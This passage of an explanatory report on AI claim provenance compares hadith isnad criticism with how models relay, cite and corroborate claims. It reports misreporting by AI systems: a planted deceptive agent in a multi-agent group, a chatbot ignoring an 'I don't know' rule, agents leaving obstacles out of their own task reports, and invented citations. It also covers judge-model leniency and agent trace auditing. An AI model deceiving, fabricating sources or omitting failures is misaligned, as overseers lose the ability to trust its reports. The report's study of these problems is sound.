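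The shared-source calculation applies here, but the errors in repeated readings of one document were also correlated, at 0.72. The extra reports were therefore weak evidence even of what the document said.

Bara also tried to detect shared origins from the text of the reports, using a program that grouped similar reports so that each group would count once. The program's output changed greatly when the model presented its findings differently, but hardly at all when the number of documents behind them changed fourfold. Shared wording is therefore a much poorer guide to the origins of models' reports than to those of hadiths, where it helps historians trace a report to its common link.

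*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) describes three models making the same error on a live question. They had to decide whether a US budget bill that became law would cut Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, by at least $800 billion. All three received the same sources and identified the implied cuts of about $825 billion, but they answered wrongly because the sources did not confirm that the bill had become law. Because the models all agreed, a vote could not correct the error, though another document might have.

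A judge model may not catch such errors either. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents read a shared feed of material that suggested a false rumour. Acceptance of the rumour stayed above 50% both under a majority vote and when a judge that could see the original material reviewed the agents' conclusions.

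### How a group settles on an error

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes two causes of false consensus, in which agents agree on something untrue. Agents may separately make the same mistake because they use similar models, or they may talk to each other and move towards what the others seem to believe.

*When Truth Is Distributed* (Yan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of five agents that talked to each other. Each agent saw part of a story in which people moved an object around, and together the agents had enough information to work out where it ended up. Each group used a single model, either GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro or Grok-4.5. Before the agents communicated, no group had a majority for the right place. After they shared testimony and held three rounds of discussion, 72.5% of the groups did.

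Yan and colleagues then made one agent in each group lie. The share of groups in which most of the other agents found the right place fell to 14.2%. About half of the failures ended with a majority choosing the false location, and the rest ended without agreement. In a further test, honest agents kept repeating the liar's story after the liar had left the discussion. A random error would probably do less harm than these lies did, because the liar had seen where the object ended up, so the group lost an important witness as well as gaining a false report.

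A planted error can also spread even when no agent lies to defend it. In *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a single false statement reached most or all of the agents in four team layouts as they reused each other's messages. *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives an example in which seven agents start divided over whether frightened spiders run towards people for protection. By the third round, all seven wrongly accept that they do. In another example, an agent defends its answer with the words "Sustained agreement justifies True."

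In *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), simulated groups based on two small models accepted known falsehoods in 83% and 88% of runs, while groups based on four other models rejected them. One of those four also tended to reject true claims, so its rejection of falsehoods was not a sign of better judgement. An overseer who wants several opinions should collect each agent's answer before the agents see one another's, because later agreement may be conformity.

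### Models as judges of similar models

Developers often use one model to grade another's work. Without an answer key, the judge can only compare that work with the answers it would give, so it will pass any mistake that it would have made itself. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. The judges also underrated more accurate models, because they marked correct answers wrong on questions they would have got wrong themselves.

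Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges mark free-text answers from a range of models. Each judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). When the researchers controlled for accuracy, the link between similarity and score weakened but remained for every judge.

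Judges' favouritism towards their own family of models is easy to overestimate, since those models may really give better answers, as *Who Judges Matters* (2026) points out. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of how models handle risks to children, adjusted for each judge's strictness and the general quality of each model's responses. Over 7,489 decisions, judges were still modestly lenient towards their own family, but not enough to change the ranking of the models much. For factual claims, the greater danger is probably that the judge lacks the same knowledge as the model it is checking. If the model that added the claim about worn seals to the pump report also checks the report, it will probably find the claim as plausible as before.

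### Whether models weigh their sources

A model that merges several documents also has to judge which are reliable. In *TrustTrade*, Li, Gonsalves and colleagues (2026) argue that trading agents show "uniform trust", treating all the information they retrieve as equally reliable. When 19 Harvard students and faculty members made the same kind of trading decisions, they gave more time and weight to company accounts and market data than to news and public sentiment. An agent based on a small model, by contrast, earned less and had larger temporary losses when it had news, sentiment and accounts to consider than when it had only market data.

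Returns on three stocks over one quarter are a very indirect measure of how a model weighs sources. The remedy in *TrustTrade* also gives more weight to information on which several models agree, which leaves it vulnerable to errors the models share.

A more direct test found that models do trust some sources more than others. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models pairs of tables that disagreed about an invented person, building or event, with each table naming an invented source. Eleven of the models preferred both government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users.

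However, repetition could reverse these preferences. Schuster and colleagues set a government agency against social media users in three ways and measured how far the models' preferences moved:

- Two users each supplied a copy of the same table. Preferences moved by 34 percentage points on average, and every model now favoured the users.
- One user's table appeared twice. Preferences moved by 30 points, although there was no second source.
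- Two users' names appeared above a single table. Preferences moved by only 6 points.

The models responded to how many copies of the text they saw and largely ignored how many people it came from, which is the opposite of what hadith critics tried to do. Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore repetition weakened the effect but usually did not restore their original preferences. Extra training, combined with a prompt about credibility, reduced the effect by up to 79% in one small model. The tests made the models choose between fixed answers without reasoning first, so a leading model that is allowed to reason might do better.

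Asking a model to judge each source may not help much either. In a preliminary test in *ConflictScore* (2026), having a model rate the trustworthiness of its documents before it rewrote its answers raised its score from 85.03 to 85.19.

### Who checks in a team of agents

A claim that has passed through many agents may look well checked even if each agent left the checking to another. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for it by asking a single agent and a team of one manager and eight programmers, all using the same Claude model, to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose a compromise.

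With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the team's program detected sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The gap was about 35 points with two other models and five points or less with the remaining two. Greater capability did not always widen the gap, since Mythos Preview had the smallest one, at three points, on a second task of recommending news articles without spreading misinformation.

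Another model read the transcripts of the sepsis runs. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, even though a test by any one of a team's nine agents counted. They were also less likely to notice that the program was missing patients, or to try to fix the problem after noticing it. Across all five models, single agents outscored teams by an average of 24 points, but by only 4 after the researchers adjusted for testing, noticing and fixing. The model reading the transcripts knew how each run had ended, which may have influenced its labels. On the news task, these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

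Srinivasan and colleagues tried a group chat and had agents review each other's work, in some versions with instructions to look for safety problems, but neither remedy reliably helped. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification from the manager with a safety lead, a programmer who was responsible for the whole program and could change any file. The lead made testing and fixing more common. The specification did not, but it seems to have made the agents more cautious.

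These experiments measured only how Claude models chose between patients and money, so they do not show how often teams pass on false statements. But they give an overseer reason to ask which agent was supposed to compare the figure of 14 with the log, and whether it did, because four agents may have handled the figure without any of them checking it.

### Where agreement does count

Yan and colleagues' experiment shows that agents using the same model can corroborate each other when they have different evidence. The five agents in each group had seen different events, and honest discussion usually led them to an answer that none of the groups had reached beforehand. Bara's result with separate documents suggests the same. A storeroom record of parts for 14 repairs would therefore support the pump report better than ten more models reading the log.

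Using a different method can also help. A short program that counts the entries in the log doesn't rely on typical pump failure rates, so it should not share a model's tendency to replace unusual figures with typical ones, although a faulty scan would cause errors in both. None of these experiments measured how often programs and models err together, so the argument for computed answers is based on reasoning about how each method fails.

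*Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) argues that, without assumptions about the agents in a pool, only judgements from outside the pool can show how much all of them missed. The same problem can affect AI safety research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a hypothetical AI agent that writes ten papers, each with evidence that the agent's successor is not secretly pursuing its own goals. The papers share the agent's blind spots and perhaps its methods, so they are weaker evidence than ten independent studies.

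Disagreement between models is still useful for finding errors. Kohli's nine models were right 90.9% of the time when they all agreed, but the majority was right only 63.1% of the time when at least one disagreed. An overseer who can check only a few claims should start with those on which the models disagree.

### From test questions to live claims

Researchers can measure shared errors on test questions because the questions have an answer key, but the resulting correlations may not hold for other tasks. With the same nine models, the correlation was 0.33 on one of Kohli's datasets and 0.44 on another.

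Most of these tests also offered only two to ten possible answers. By Laplace's reasoning, agreement on a figure such as 14 may be stronger evidence than agreement in these tests, unless both models received the same faulty text. The tests mainly measure models' false beliefs and poor judgments, but many errors in a claim chain come from the text the models were given.

An overseer can get a more relevant figure by checking a sample of claims from their own system against the original documents. Kohli found that the effective number stabilized after about 200 questions, but those models were wrong about a third of the time. If a model is wrong on 5% of claims, a sample of 200 contains only about ten of its errors, which is too few to estimate reliably how often a second model shares them.

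## Audits of the sources that deployed AI systems give

Journalists, librarians and computer scientists have checked the citations in answers from public AI products. Their audits suggest that leading systems now seldom cite a page that doesn't exist, but often cite pages that don't support the claims they are cited for. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links.

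### Five faults

A citation can fail in at least five ways, shown here with the pump report:

| Fault | Example | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source | The report cites an inspection certificate that nobody issued | Looking for the source |
| Unsupported claim | The log exists but gives no number of failures | Reading the source |
| Unused source | The log gives 14 failures, but the model took the figure from the bulletin | Changing the source and asking again |
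| AI-written or copied source | The "inspection report" is a text that another model wrote from the log | Finding out who wrote the source, and from what |
| Hidden intermediary | The model read only a summary of the log but cites the log | A record of what the model read |

An auditor who has only the answer and a web browser can find invented sources and unsupported claims. The other faults are harder to find because the citation leads to a real document that says what the answer says. Most audits therefore measure invented sources and unsupported claims, and an answer can pass such an audit and still have a false chain.

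### Invented sources

A link that an AI system cites can be dead because the page has disappeared or because the system invented the address. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) used the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, to distinguish the two. They classed a dead link as stale if the archive had a copy of the page and as invented if it didn't. On 100 research questions, ten systems from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic invented between 3% and 13% of their links by this test, and between 5% and 18% of the links failed for either reason. Rao and colleagues call their rates of invention lower bounds, but the test can also overcount, because it classes a real page as invented if the page disappeared before the archive copied it.

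Deep-research agents, which run many searches and write a long report, invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for models that search more briefly. The agents' average mostly reflects Google's product, which supplied 11,309 of their 15,430 links and invented 13.3% of its own. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%, a lower rate than six of the eight models that search more briefly.

Those systems date from 2025. A later audit, *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), recorded one failure in 2,159 checks of links from GPT-5.4. Scholarly references have improved too. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) tested Claude, Google's NotebookLM and OpenAI's Codex against a set of 102 articles and found only one invented article, which had the identifier of an unrelated paper. Smaller errors, such as wrong page numbers and wrong titles on real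 articles, were more common.

Developers can remove most dead links automatically. Rao and colleagues gave three models a program that checks links and let them correct their answers. The share of failing links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, the same paper elsewhere reports a rate of 1.8% for GPT-5.1's invented links alone. The program could not classify 10% to 20% of the links, often because a website blocked it. A smaller model ran the program but kept proposing addresses that the program had already flagged.

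This experiment checked only whether the links worked. A model that replaces a dead link with a working one does so after writing the sentence, so it may be replacing an invented source with a real one that the sentence was not based on.

### Invented references in court filings and research papers

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a case from 2023 that Rao and colleagues mention, a New York lawyer filed a brief containing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and received a sanction for it. Researchers have since counted similar inventions in published papers:

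- The detection company GPTZero scanned 4,841 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, and found 100 invented citations in 53 of them. According to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), three to five experts had reviewed each paper.
- Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 papers with at least one invented reference at three conferences on language technology in 2024 and 2025. Half of them came from the most recent conference.
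- *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found 30 invented references in 14 papers on computing education. At one conference, the number rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

These counts don't prove that a model wrote each reference, but their rise is consistent with the spread of AI writing tools. Invented references are still a small share of all references, and automatic checks can greatly overcount them. *Testing Our Foundations* began with 464 suspicious references, of which only 30 remained after a conservative manual check.

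*Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) corrects a larger error of this kind in its first version, which reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers led to no identifiable work. A reader's question about how that figure fitted with the rest of the paper led to a re-audit. The corrected version warns that auditors can mistake their tool's errors for errors in the literature.

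*Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* argues that an invented reference in a survey could spread to many papers, because later authors often reuse surveys' reference lists, but it does not measure how often such references spread. Each copy would make the invented work look better established, much as new isnads did for the notebook of forged hadiths in praise of reason.

### How auditors score support

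Auditors usually score support one statement at a time:

1. Split the answer into separate claims.
2. Match each claim to its citations. Onweller and colleagues' program applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it.
3. Fetch the cited page.
4. Have a person or a model decide whether the page supports the claim.

The result depends heavily on which verdicts the judge can give. *CompareDR* (2026) allows four verdicts on a cited claim: supported, partly supported, contradicted and too little material to tell. A page that the auditor cannot open does not count as a contradiction. Suppose the report cites the log for "The pump failed 14 times in 2025, twice as often as in 2024", and the log covers only 2025. *CompareDR* would rate this claim partly supported. Onweller and colleagues use only two scores, and a claim scores zero if the page contradicts it, doesn't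 mention it or leaves it uncertain.

*OpenBioRQ* (2026) tests AI agents on unsolved biomedical questions. Its judge model examined 4,649 citations of real papers and trials and found full support for 37% of the claims, partial support for 47% and no support for 16%. The support rate is therefore 37% or 84%, depending on whether partial support counts.

Auditors also have to decide which claims to include. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) gives the supported share of claims with citations and, separately, of all claims. If a report makes 50 claims, cites sources for 20 of them, and those sources support 16 of the 20, the figures are 80% and 32%. A model can raise the first figure by citing sources only for its safest claims.

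An audit is also a claim chain and can lose information along the way. To save money, *Beyond Single-shot Writing* used a small model to summarise each web page for the judge. If the summary left out the supporting sentence, the judge would count that omission against the report. The judges in *OpenBioRQ* read only titles and abstracts, so they had no access to evidence in the body of a paper.

*OpenBioRQ* used two judges. GLM-5.1 found no support for 15.9% of the citations, and Claude Opus 4.7 found none for 10.6%. GLM-5.1 was stricter than Opus towards the other two models in the test but more lenient towards itself, rejecting 57% of its own citations while Opus rejected 65% of them. This fits the leniency that judges in other experiments showed towards models from their own family, but GLM-5.1 had only 97 citations.

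### How often the cited page supports the claim

Onweller and colleagues, who work at the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, had 14 models research questions from a set of 130 and write reports with citations. These are the results for six of the models:

| Model | Links that worked | Pages on the right topic | Claims the page supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
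| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the two newer models in this table that have a direct predecessor, both did worse on support than the version before. Developers have since released stronger models, and these figures may not hold for them.

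The paper calls the last column factual accuracy, but it measures only whether the cited page supports the claim. A true claim can therefore score zero, even if the model read it on another page. *CompareDR* avoids this confusion by giving one verdict on the citation, which uses only the cited page, and another on the fact, which can use all the evidence.

Onweller and colleagues also varied the number of tool calls, such as searches, that two models could make. With two calls, the cited pages supported 79% of GPT-5.4's claims and 80% of Claude Opus 4.6's. With 150 calls, those figures fell to 17% and 58%, an average drop of 42 percentage points (written as "42%" in the paper). Nearly all the cited pages were still on the right topic.

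Onweller and colleagues attribute the fall to information overload. Another possible cause is that a model that has read more writes more specific claims, which are harder to match to a single page. The judge may also have been given too little of each page. The relevance check used only 5,000 characters, and if the support check had a similar limit, it would have missed details deep in long documents. Whatever the cause, an overseer should not assume that a report is better sourced because the agent searched for longer.

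Quotations are easier to check than paraphrases. NotebookLM altered seven quotations in its literature review, and in the same test one quotation credited to an article came from a referee's comment. A program that searches for the exact words would catch both kinds of error without interpreting the text.

### Journalists who graded answers about the news

In late May and early June 2025, journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 news questions. The EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports the journalists' grades for 2,709 answers. The journalists did not know which assistant had written each answer, according to DW (2025).

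An audit of four AI assistants found a significant problem with the sources in 31% of answers. The rate was 72% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity, so the average without Gemini was about 18%. "Significant problem" covers several faults, including claims that the source did not support and answers with no sources at all. Gemini gave no direct link in 42% of its answers. ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini also invented links, including some to broadcasters' websites. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK worried that readers who followed an invented link to its site would think it had quietly removed an article.

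Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. The request let journalists check answers against reporting they knew well, but may have caused some of the errors. Gemini often credited a statement to the broadcaster but linked to another organisation or gave no link.

These figures are a baseline for 2025. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted them in July 2026. The only comparison over time comes from the BBC, whose journalists had run an earlier round. They found a significant problem of any kind in 51% of answers in the earlier round and 37% in the later one.

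Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, a newer audit, covers 12,542 answers from four chatbots and reports that 90% of those about the US midterm elections were materially flawed. An answer counts as flawed if it has a clear partisan lean or cites a foreign state-controlled outlet, even if its facts are right. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) puts the share of election answers with a factual error at nearly 36%.

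The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI also found that the answers with the strongest-looking citations were the most likely to contain buried errors. Those answers may be longer and so have more room for error, but a reader who takes good citations as a sign of accuracy would still be misled.

Auditors tend to choose difficult questions, and the choice of question has a large effect on the results. In the broadcasters' study, 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries are hosting the 2026 World Cup. An overseer whose system answers routine questions about pumps can't assume that either rate applies.

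The answers can also change from day to day. The British charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that the chatbots answered many of the questions accurately, but that they attributed information to sources unevenly and were clearly inconsistent in a few cases.

The same model can cite different sources in different products. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of answers about mental health in seven languages, tested consumer products and APIs separately because a product adds its own systems for finding and selecting sources. A company that builds on a model through its API should therefore not rely on an audit of the public chatbot.

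### Sources the model did not use

None of these grades show whether a model relied on the page it cited. A test like Abbas and colleagues' false dates could show this, but outsiders can seldom run one on a commercial product because they don't control the pages it retrieves. *CITECHOICE* (2026) avoids this problem by imitating a search product with stored copies of web pages. The researchers ask a model the same question repeatedly and vary how the documents appear, without telling the model that they are comparing documents. If the model cites a different document when only the presentation has changed, its citations are unreliable evidence of where the answer came from.

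*From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) warns against treating the citations a system displays as a complete record of what it retrieved. It points to earlier research in which the pages a system apparently visited differed from those it cited.

Readers can sometimes see that an AI system didn't use a source it listed. When asked about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico, Perplexity listed nine pages from the Belgian broadcaster VRT but referred to only three of them. The others included articles on first-class train seats and a mumps outbreak in 2012. Yle, the Finnish broadcaster, used the term "ceremonial citations" for references that look like research but don't support the claims. These are fairly harmless if the reader opens them. An unused page that happens to agree with the answer is more misleading, because opening it seems to confirm that the answer came from it.

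### Sources that are themselves fabricated

A citation can pass a check of whether the source supports the claim even when the claim is fabricated. Euronews (2025) reports that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested chatbots by asking whether the leader of Moldova's parliament had compared Moldovans to a "flock of sheep". The claim came from a fake news report that imitated a Romanian outlet and used AI-generated audio of his voice. Six chatbots repeated it as fact, and several linked to sites in the Pravda network, a Russian influence operation.

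If those pages contained the claim, an auditor who checked only whether they supported the answers would have marked the answers correct and missed the fault further back in the chain. Auditors also have to assess whoever wrote the cited page, just as hadith critics looked beyond the last narrator.

A year later, Reporters Without Borders (RSF) found that chatbots were still drawing on Russian state media, as Euronews reports in *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026). In Forum AI's audit, 35% of answers on foreign policy cited state-controlled media. Such a citation is a fault when the answer presents a government's position as established fact, but a government's own website is a good source for what its position is.

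None of these audits counted how many of the cited pages an AI system had written. Such a count would be difficult, because it is seldom clear from a page who or what wrote it. The overseer of the pump report has the same difficulty with the sister plant's inspection report, which may be a model's summary.

### Hadiths written by AI

A language model can also compose a hadith with an isnad. In *The Problem of Hadith Fabrication with Artificial Intelligence*, Yılmaz (2025) asked GPT-4o to write texts in the style of the Prophet's sayings. The model imitated both isnad and matn well enough for the texts to look authentic, but it did not check whether the narrators had met or whether any original source contained the words. Yılmaz calls this a new kind of fabrication because the model has no intention to deceive. Because Yılmaz asked for imitations, the test doesn't show how often a model invents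 a hadith for someone who wants a real one.

*The Illusion of Knowledge* (El Ganadi, 2026) lists fabricated hadiths among the errors that staff encountered while working on the Digital Maktaba project, but gives no count. The project is building an AI-assisted library of Islamic texts in Palermo. It also set up a GPT-4 chatbot as a librarian and instructed it to answer "I don't know" when it lacked the information. The chatbot frequently made up an answer anyway, and acknowledged breaking the rule only when a user pointed it out.

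Searching the surviving collections would expose a hadith invented by a model much better than grading its narrators or examining its content. Grading would fail if the model had chosen respected names, and the content might show none of the signs of forgery that critics looked for. The collections are finite, so a hadith that appears in none of them is almost certainly invented, but no comparable list exists for claims about pumps.

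The search is hard to automate because a program must first recognise which words are supposed to be a quotation. In a 2025 competition that El Ganadi describes, programs had to mark exactly where verses of the Quran and hadiths began and ended in models' answers. The best program scored 67% on a measure that penalises both missed quotations and false alarms.

Models are better at explaining how to trace a hadith than these failures suggest. In *Analisis Perbandingan Respons ChatGPT dan Gemini dalam Penyelidikan Takhrīj al-Ḥadīth*, Alit and Aris (2026) asked ChatGPT and Gemini questions in Arabic about the principles of tracing, ways to find a source, diagrams of isnads and the written report of a search. Both models correctly identified the main narrators in an isnad. Alit and Aris considered ChatGPT more rigorous and closer to classical practice, and Gemini better organised.

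Gemini gave better advice than ChatGPT on finding a hadith about a man who prayed badly. Gemini suggested searching by topic, whereas ChatGPT suggested searching by the opening words, which differ between versions. Another question used a text that combined two hadiths about the skins of dead animals. Alit and Aris thought no single method was enough for that text and recommended searching by both wording and topic.

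Alit and Aris based the comparison on their own judgement, without scores, and many of the questions were about how to search for a hadith rather than where it is. A model can describe the search method correctly and still cite a page that doesn't contain the hadith. Alit and Aris advise readers to check the answers against the original books.

### Hidden intermediaries

When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini credited one claim to a Wikipedia page but gave no link. That page credited the claim to "some media outlets" and referred to a paywalled article in *Le Monde*. The broadcasters' report criticizes this chain of sources for ending without showing where the claim began.

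Wikipedia was a common intermediary. Of the 108 sources Radio-Canada counted in ChatGPT's answers to its questions, 58% were Wikipedia pages. Several broadcasters wanted the assistants to link to news articles instead of Reddit threads that summarise them.

Their objection is reasonable if the assistant then reads the article. But an assistant that reads only Wikipedia and cites it has at least named its real source. If it cited *Le Monde* without opening the article, the answer would look better sourced, but the assistant would be hiding its intermediary, which hadith critics called tadlis. An audit that marks down every Wikipedia citation could therefore reward developers for this concealment.

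Gemini sometimes did something close to this. In one answer, it credited a statement about the Los Angeles fires to the Canadian broadcaster CBC but linked to the American broadcaster NPR, and none of its five links led to CBC. A reader could notice the mismatch only because the answer included links.

### What agents leave out of their own reports

When an agent reports on a task it has carried out, its source is its own work. The agent both observed the work and is the first to relay what happened, and the reader usually has no page to check the report against. The report can mislead by omitting an obstacle that blocked part of the work, such as a missing file.

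Scoring statements one by one would not reveal such an omission, because every statement in the report can be true. Suppose an agent cannot open the pump's log for March and counts failures only in the other eleven months. It could truthfully write that it found 14 failures, and the overseer would take this as the figure for the year.

To find an omission, an auditor needs an independent list of what the report should contain. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* used such a list to check literature reviews and found that Codex had left out 5 of the 18 substantial articles. Claude included all 18, but largely because it cited 79 articles, most of the collection. To check an agent's report on its own work, an auditor needs a record of which files the agent tried to open and what happened each time.

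## Tools that record where a claim came from

A provenance record is stored data on where a claim came from and what people or programs have done to it since. Isnads were provenance records that depended on people remembering whom they had heard and being willing to say so. Software can log each step of an AI system's work as it happens. Other tools attach a signed history to a file, or search a model's training data for the origin of text the model generated without retrieving a source.

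### The pump report as a trace

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, published a general vocabulary for provenance long before AI agents became common. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) has three basic types:

- An entity is a thing, such as a file, a car or an idea.
- An activity is something that happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities.
- An agent is a person, organisation or program with some responsibility for what happened. The word is broader here than in "AI agent".

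In this notation, without the lines that declare each item, the chain behind the pump report looks like this:

```
wasAttributedTo(log, technician)

used(extract, log)
wasGeneratedBy(text, extract)
wasAssociatedWith(extract, extraction_tool)

used(summarise, text)
wasGeneratedBy(summary, summarise)
wasAssociatedWith(summarise, model_1)

used(merge, summary)
used(merge, bulletin)
used(merge, inspection_report)
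wasGeneratedBy(merged_text, merge)
wasAssociatedWith(merge, model_2)

used(write, merged_text)
wasGeneratedBy(report, write)
wasAssociatedWith(write, model_3)
```

Each group of lines after the first is one relay. An overseer who reads the trace from the bottom up, as a hadith critic worked back through an isnad, will notice at the first step that the report cites the log, although the third model used only the merged text. If the software logged every file the model opened, the citation omits three intermediaries.

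The trace does not show where the figure of 14 came from, because the second model used three documents and could have taken it from any of them. W3C warns that an activity can use one thing and produce another without the second coming from the first. For example, a painter may mix some paint and never apply it to the canvas. PROV has a separate relation for derivation, "wasDerivedFrom", but does not specify how to establish it. A single sentence can be an entity, so a system could record that the sentence about the 14 failures derives from a particular line of the log, but a person or program would first have to find out whether it does.

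PROV treats quotation as a special kind of derivation, so a trace can show which figures a system copied exactly and which passages it paraphrased.

PROV lets users name a set of provenance statements and record who produced it and when, so that readers can judge the trace as well as the document. For example, an overseer may want to know that the company that sold the factory its report-writing software also wrote the trace.

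### What agent logs capture

PROV has no specific terms for prompts or language models. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds them. It records each model call as an activity and links it to the prompt, the response, and the model's name, provider and settings. It also links each tool use to the model calls that informed it. To collect these records, a programmer adds one line to the code of each tool and calls the model through a wrapper that copies everything passing through it.

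Souza and colleagues demonstrated the system on a workflow for a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. For each layer, a physics model explores possible control decisions, a program scores them, and an AI agent based on GPT-4o chooses one. Each choice informs the next, so one bad decision can affect the layers above it. An engineer who notices a strange decision at layer 2 can retrieve the prompt and response behind it, follow the inputs back to the sensor data, and list the later decisions that depended on it.

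Hadith critics could answer the last of these queries only by searching through other people's books. If the factory discovers that its extraction tool misreads faint handwriting, the same kind of query will find every report that used the tool's output.

The evaluation was preliminary and consisted of five example queries on a workflow that imitated the planned one, because the live connection between the sensors and the simulation was still under development. Souza and colleagues give no figures for how complete the records were or how much the logging slowed the system. Their first version stored only an identifier and a name for each AI agent, although the design has room for model and tool versions. An overseer would need those versions to find out whether a transmitter had changed since its last test.

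One of the five queries is meant to retrieve the reasoning behind a decision. It returns the model's response, which shows what the model wrote about its choice and may differ from what caused that choice. Engineers can also question the database in ordinary language through another AI agent, but that agent's answers add a relay between the record and the reader.

### Links that a log cannot contain

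Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, reviewed 71 works on recording what AI agents do. They distinguish links in a record by how the system obtained them:

| Origin | How the system obtains the link | In the pump example |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumented | Software logs it as it happens | The third model received the merged text |
| Inferred | A person, a model or an experiment establishes it afterwards | The figure would have been different if the log had been different |
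| Declared | The AI agent asserts it | The report cites the log |

Declared links are the weakest of the three kinds. If a trace mixed all three without labels, readers couldn't tell which links were weaker, just as they couldn't in an isnad that didn't distinguish "I heard from" from "according to".

Logs cannot show that an output depended on an input, even if they record every word the model produces. To establish that, a system has to run the step again with the input changed or removed, as Abbas and colleagues did with their false dates. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend keeping ordinary step-by-step logs rather than more detailed ones, and spending the money saved on the ability to replay steps and on a consistent procedure for judging whether evidence supports a claim.

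Replaying takes at least one run for each possible link. The merging step in the pump example has three inputs, so three runs would give a first answer. If an agent had read 300 pages, testing each page separately would take 300 runs, and more if the agent's output varied from run to run. An overseer could run this many tests for the few claims that matter most.

Logs also tend to omit where an agent's memories came from. Some agents keep notes from one session to the next, and the memory systems that Wang and colleagues reviewed do little to record the source of each note. Tools that track influence can partly make up for this, but only within the current session. For example, if an agent saves the note "pump failed 14 times" and reads it a month later, the trace of the second session starts with the note and omits the technician, the log and the extraction tool behind it.

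### How researchers test the records

None of the 25 tests in Wang and colleagues' catalogue covers a whole chain, from the evidence and tool outputs through the agent's memory to its answer, but several cover parts of one. TRAIL, for example, tests whether a system can find the step where something went wrong in traces that people have annotated. AgenTracer introduces faults into runs of multi-agent systems and replays them to identify the agent and step responsible. Wang and colleagues built the catalogue by following citations from 15 starting works, so they may have missed a more complete test.

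There is also no agreed way to measure whether a trace is complete, because the trace doesn't show which steps went unrecorded. A tester would need to compare it with a second, exhaustive log of the same run. Accuracy is even harder to measure because people disagree about which links are correct. If a model read the manufacturer's bulletin but did not need it, one annotator may count it as a source of the report and another may not.

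The survey's descriptions of the logging systems mention no protection against later changes. This matters little to a developer debugging their own system, but it matters more to an outside auditor, because the company that runs the agent could delete an embarrassing step before handing over the log. Wang and colleagues suggest that it may be enough to sign a trace's structure, meaning its steps and their order. An auditor could then detect a deletion without seeing confidential documents, though a signed trace could still contain incorrect inferred links.

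### Signed content credentials

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) has more than 300 members and publishes a standard for signed records about images, video, audio and documents. It calls these records Content Credentials. C2PA (2025) describes their parts, which a camera or program puts together as follows:

1. It writes a set of statements about the file, such as which camera took a photograph or what edits a program made.
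2. It computes a hash of the file, which is a short string of data calculated from the contents. Changing a 14 to an 11 in a scanned log would produce a different hash.
3. It lists the statements, including the hash, and signs the list with a secret key. A matching certificate identifies the signer.
4. It stores the statements, the list and the signature together in a manifest, either inside the file or separately.

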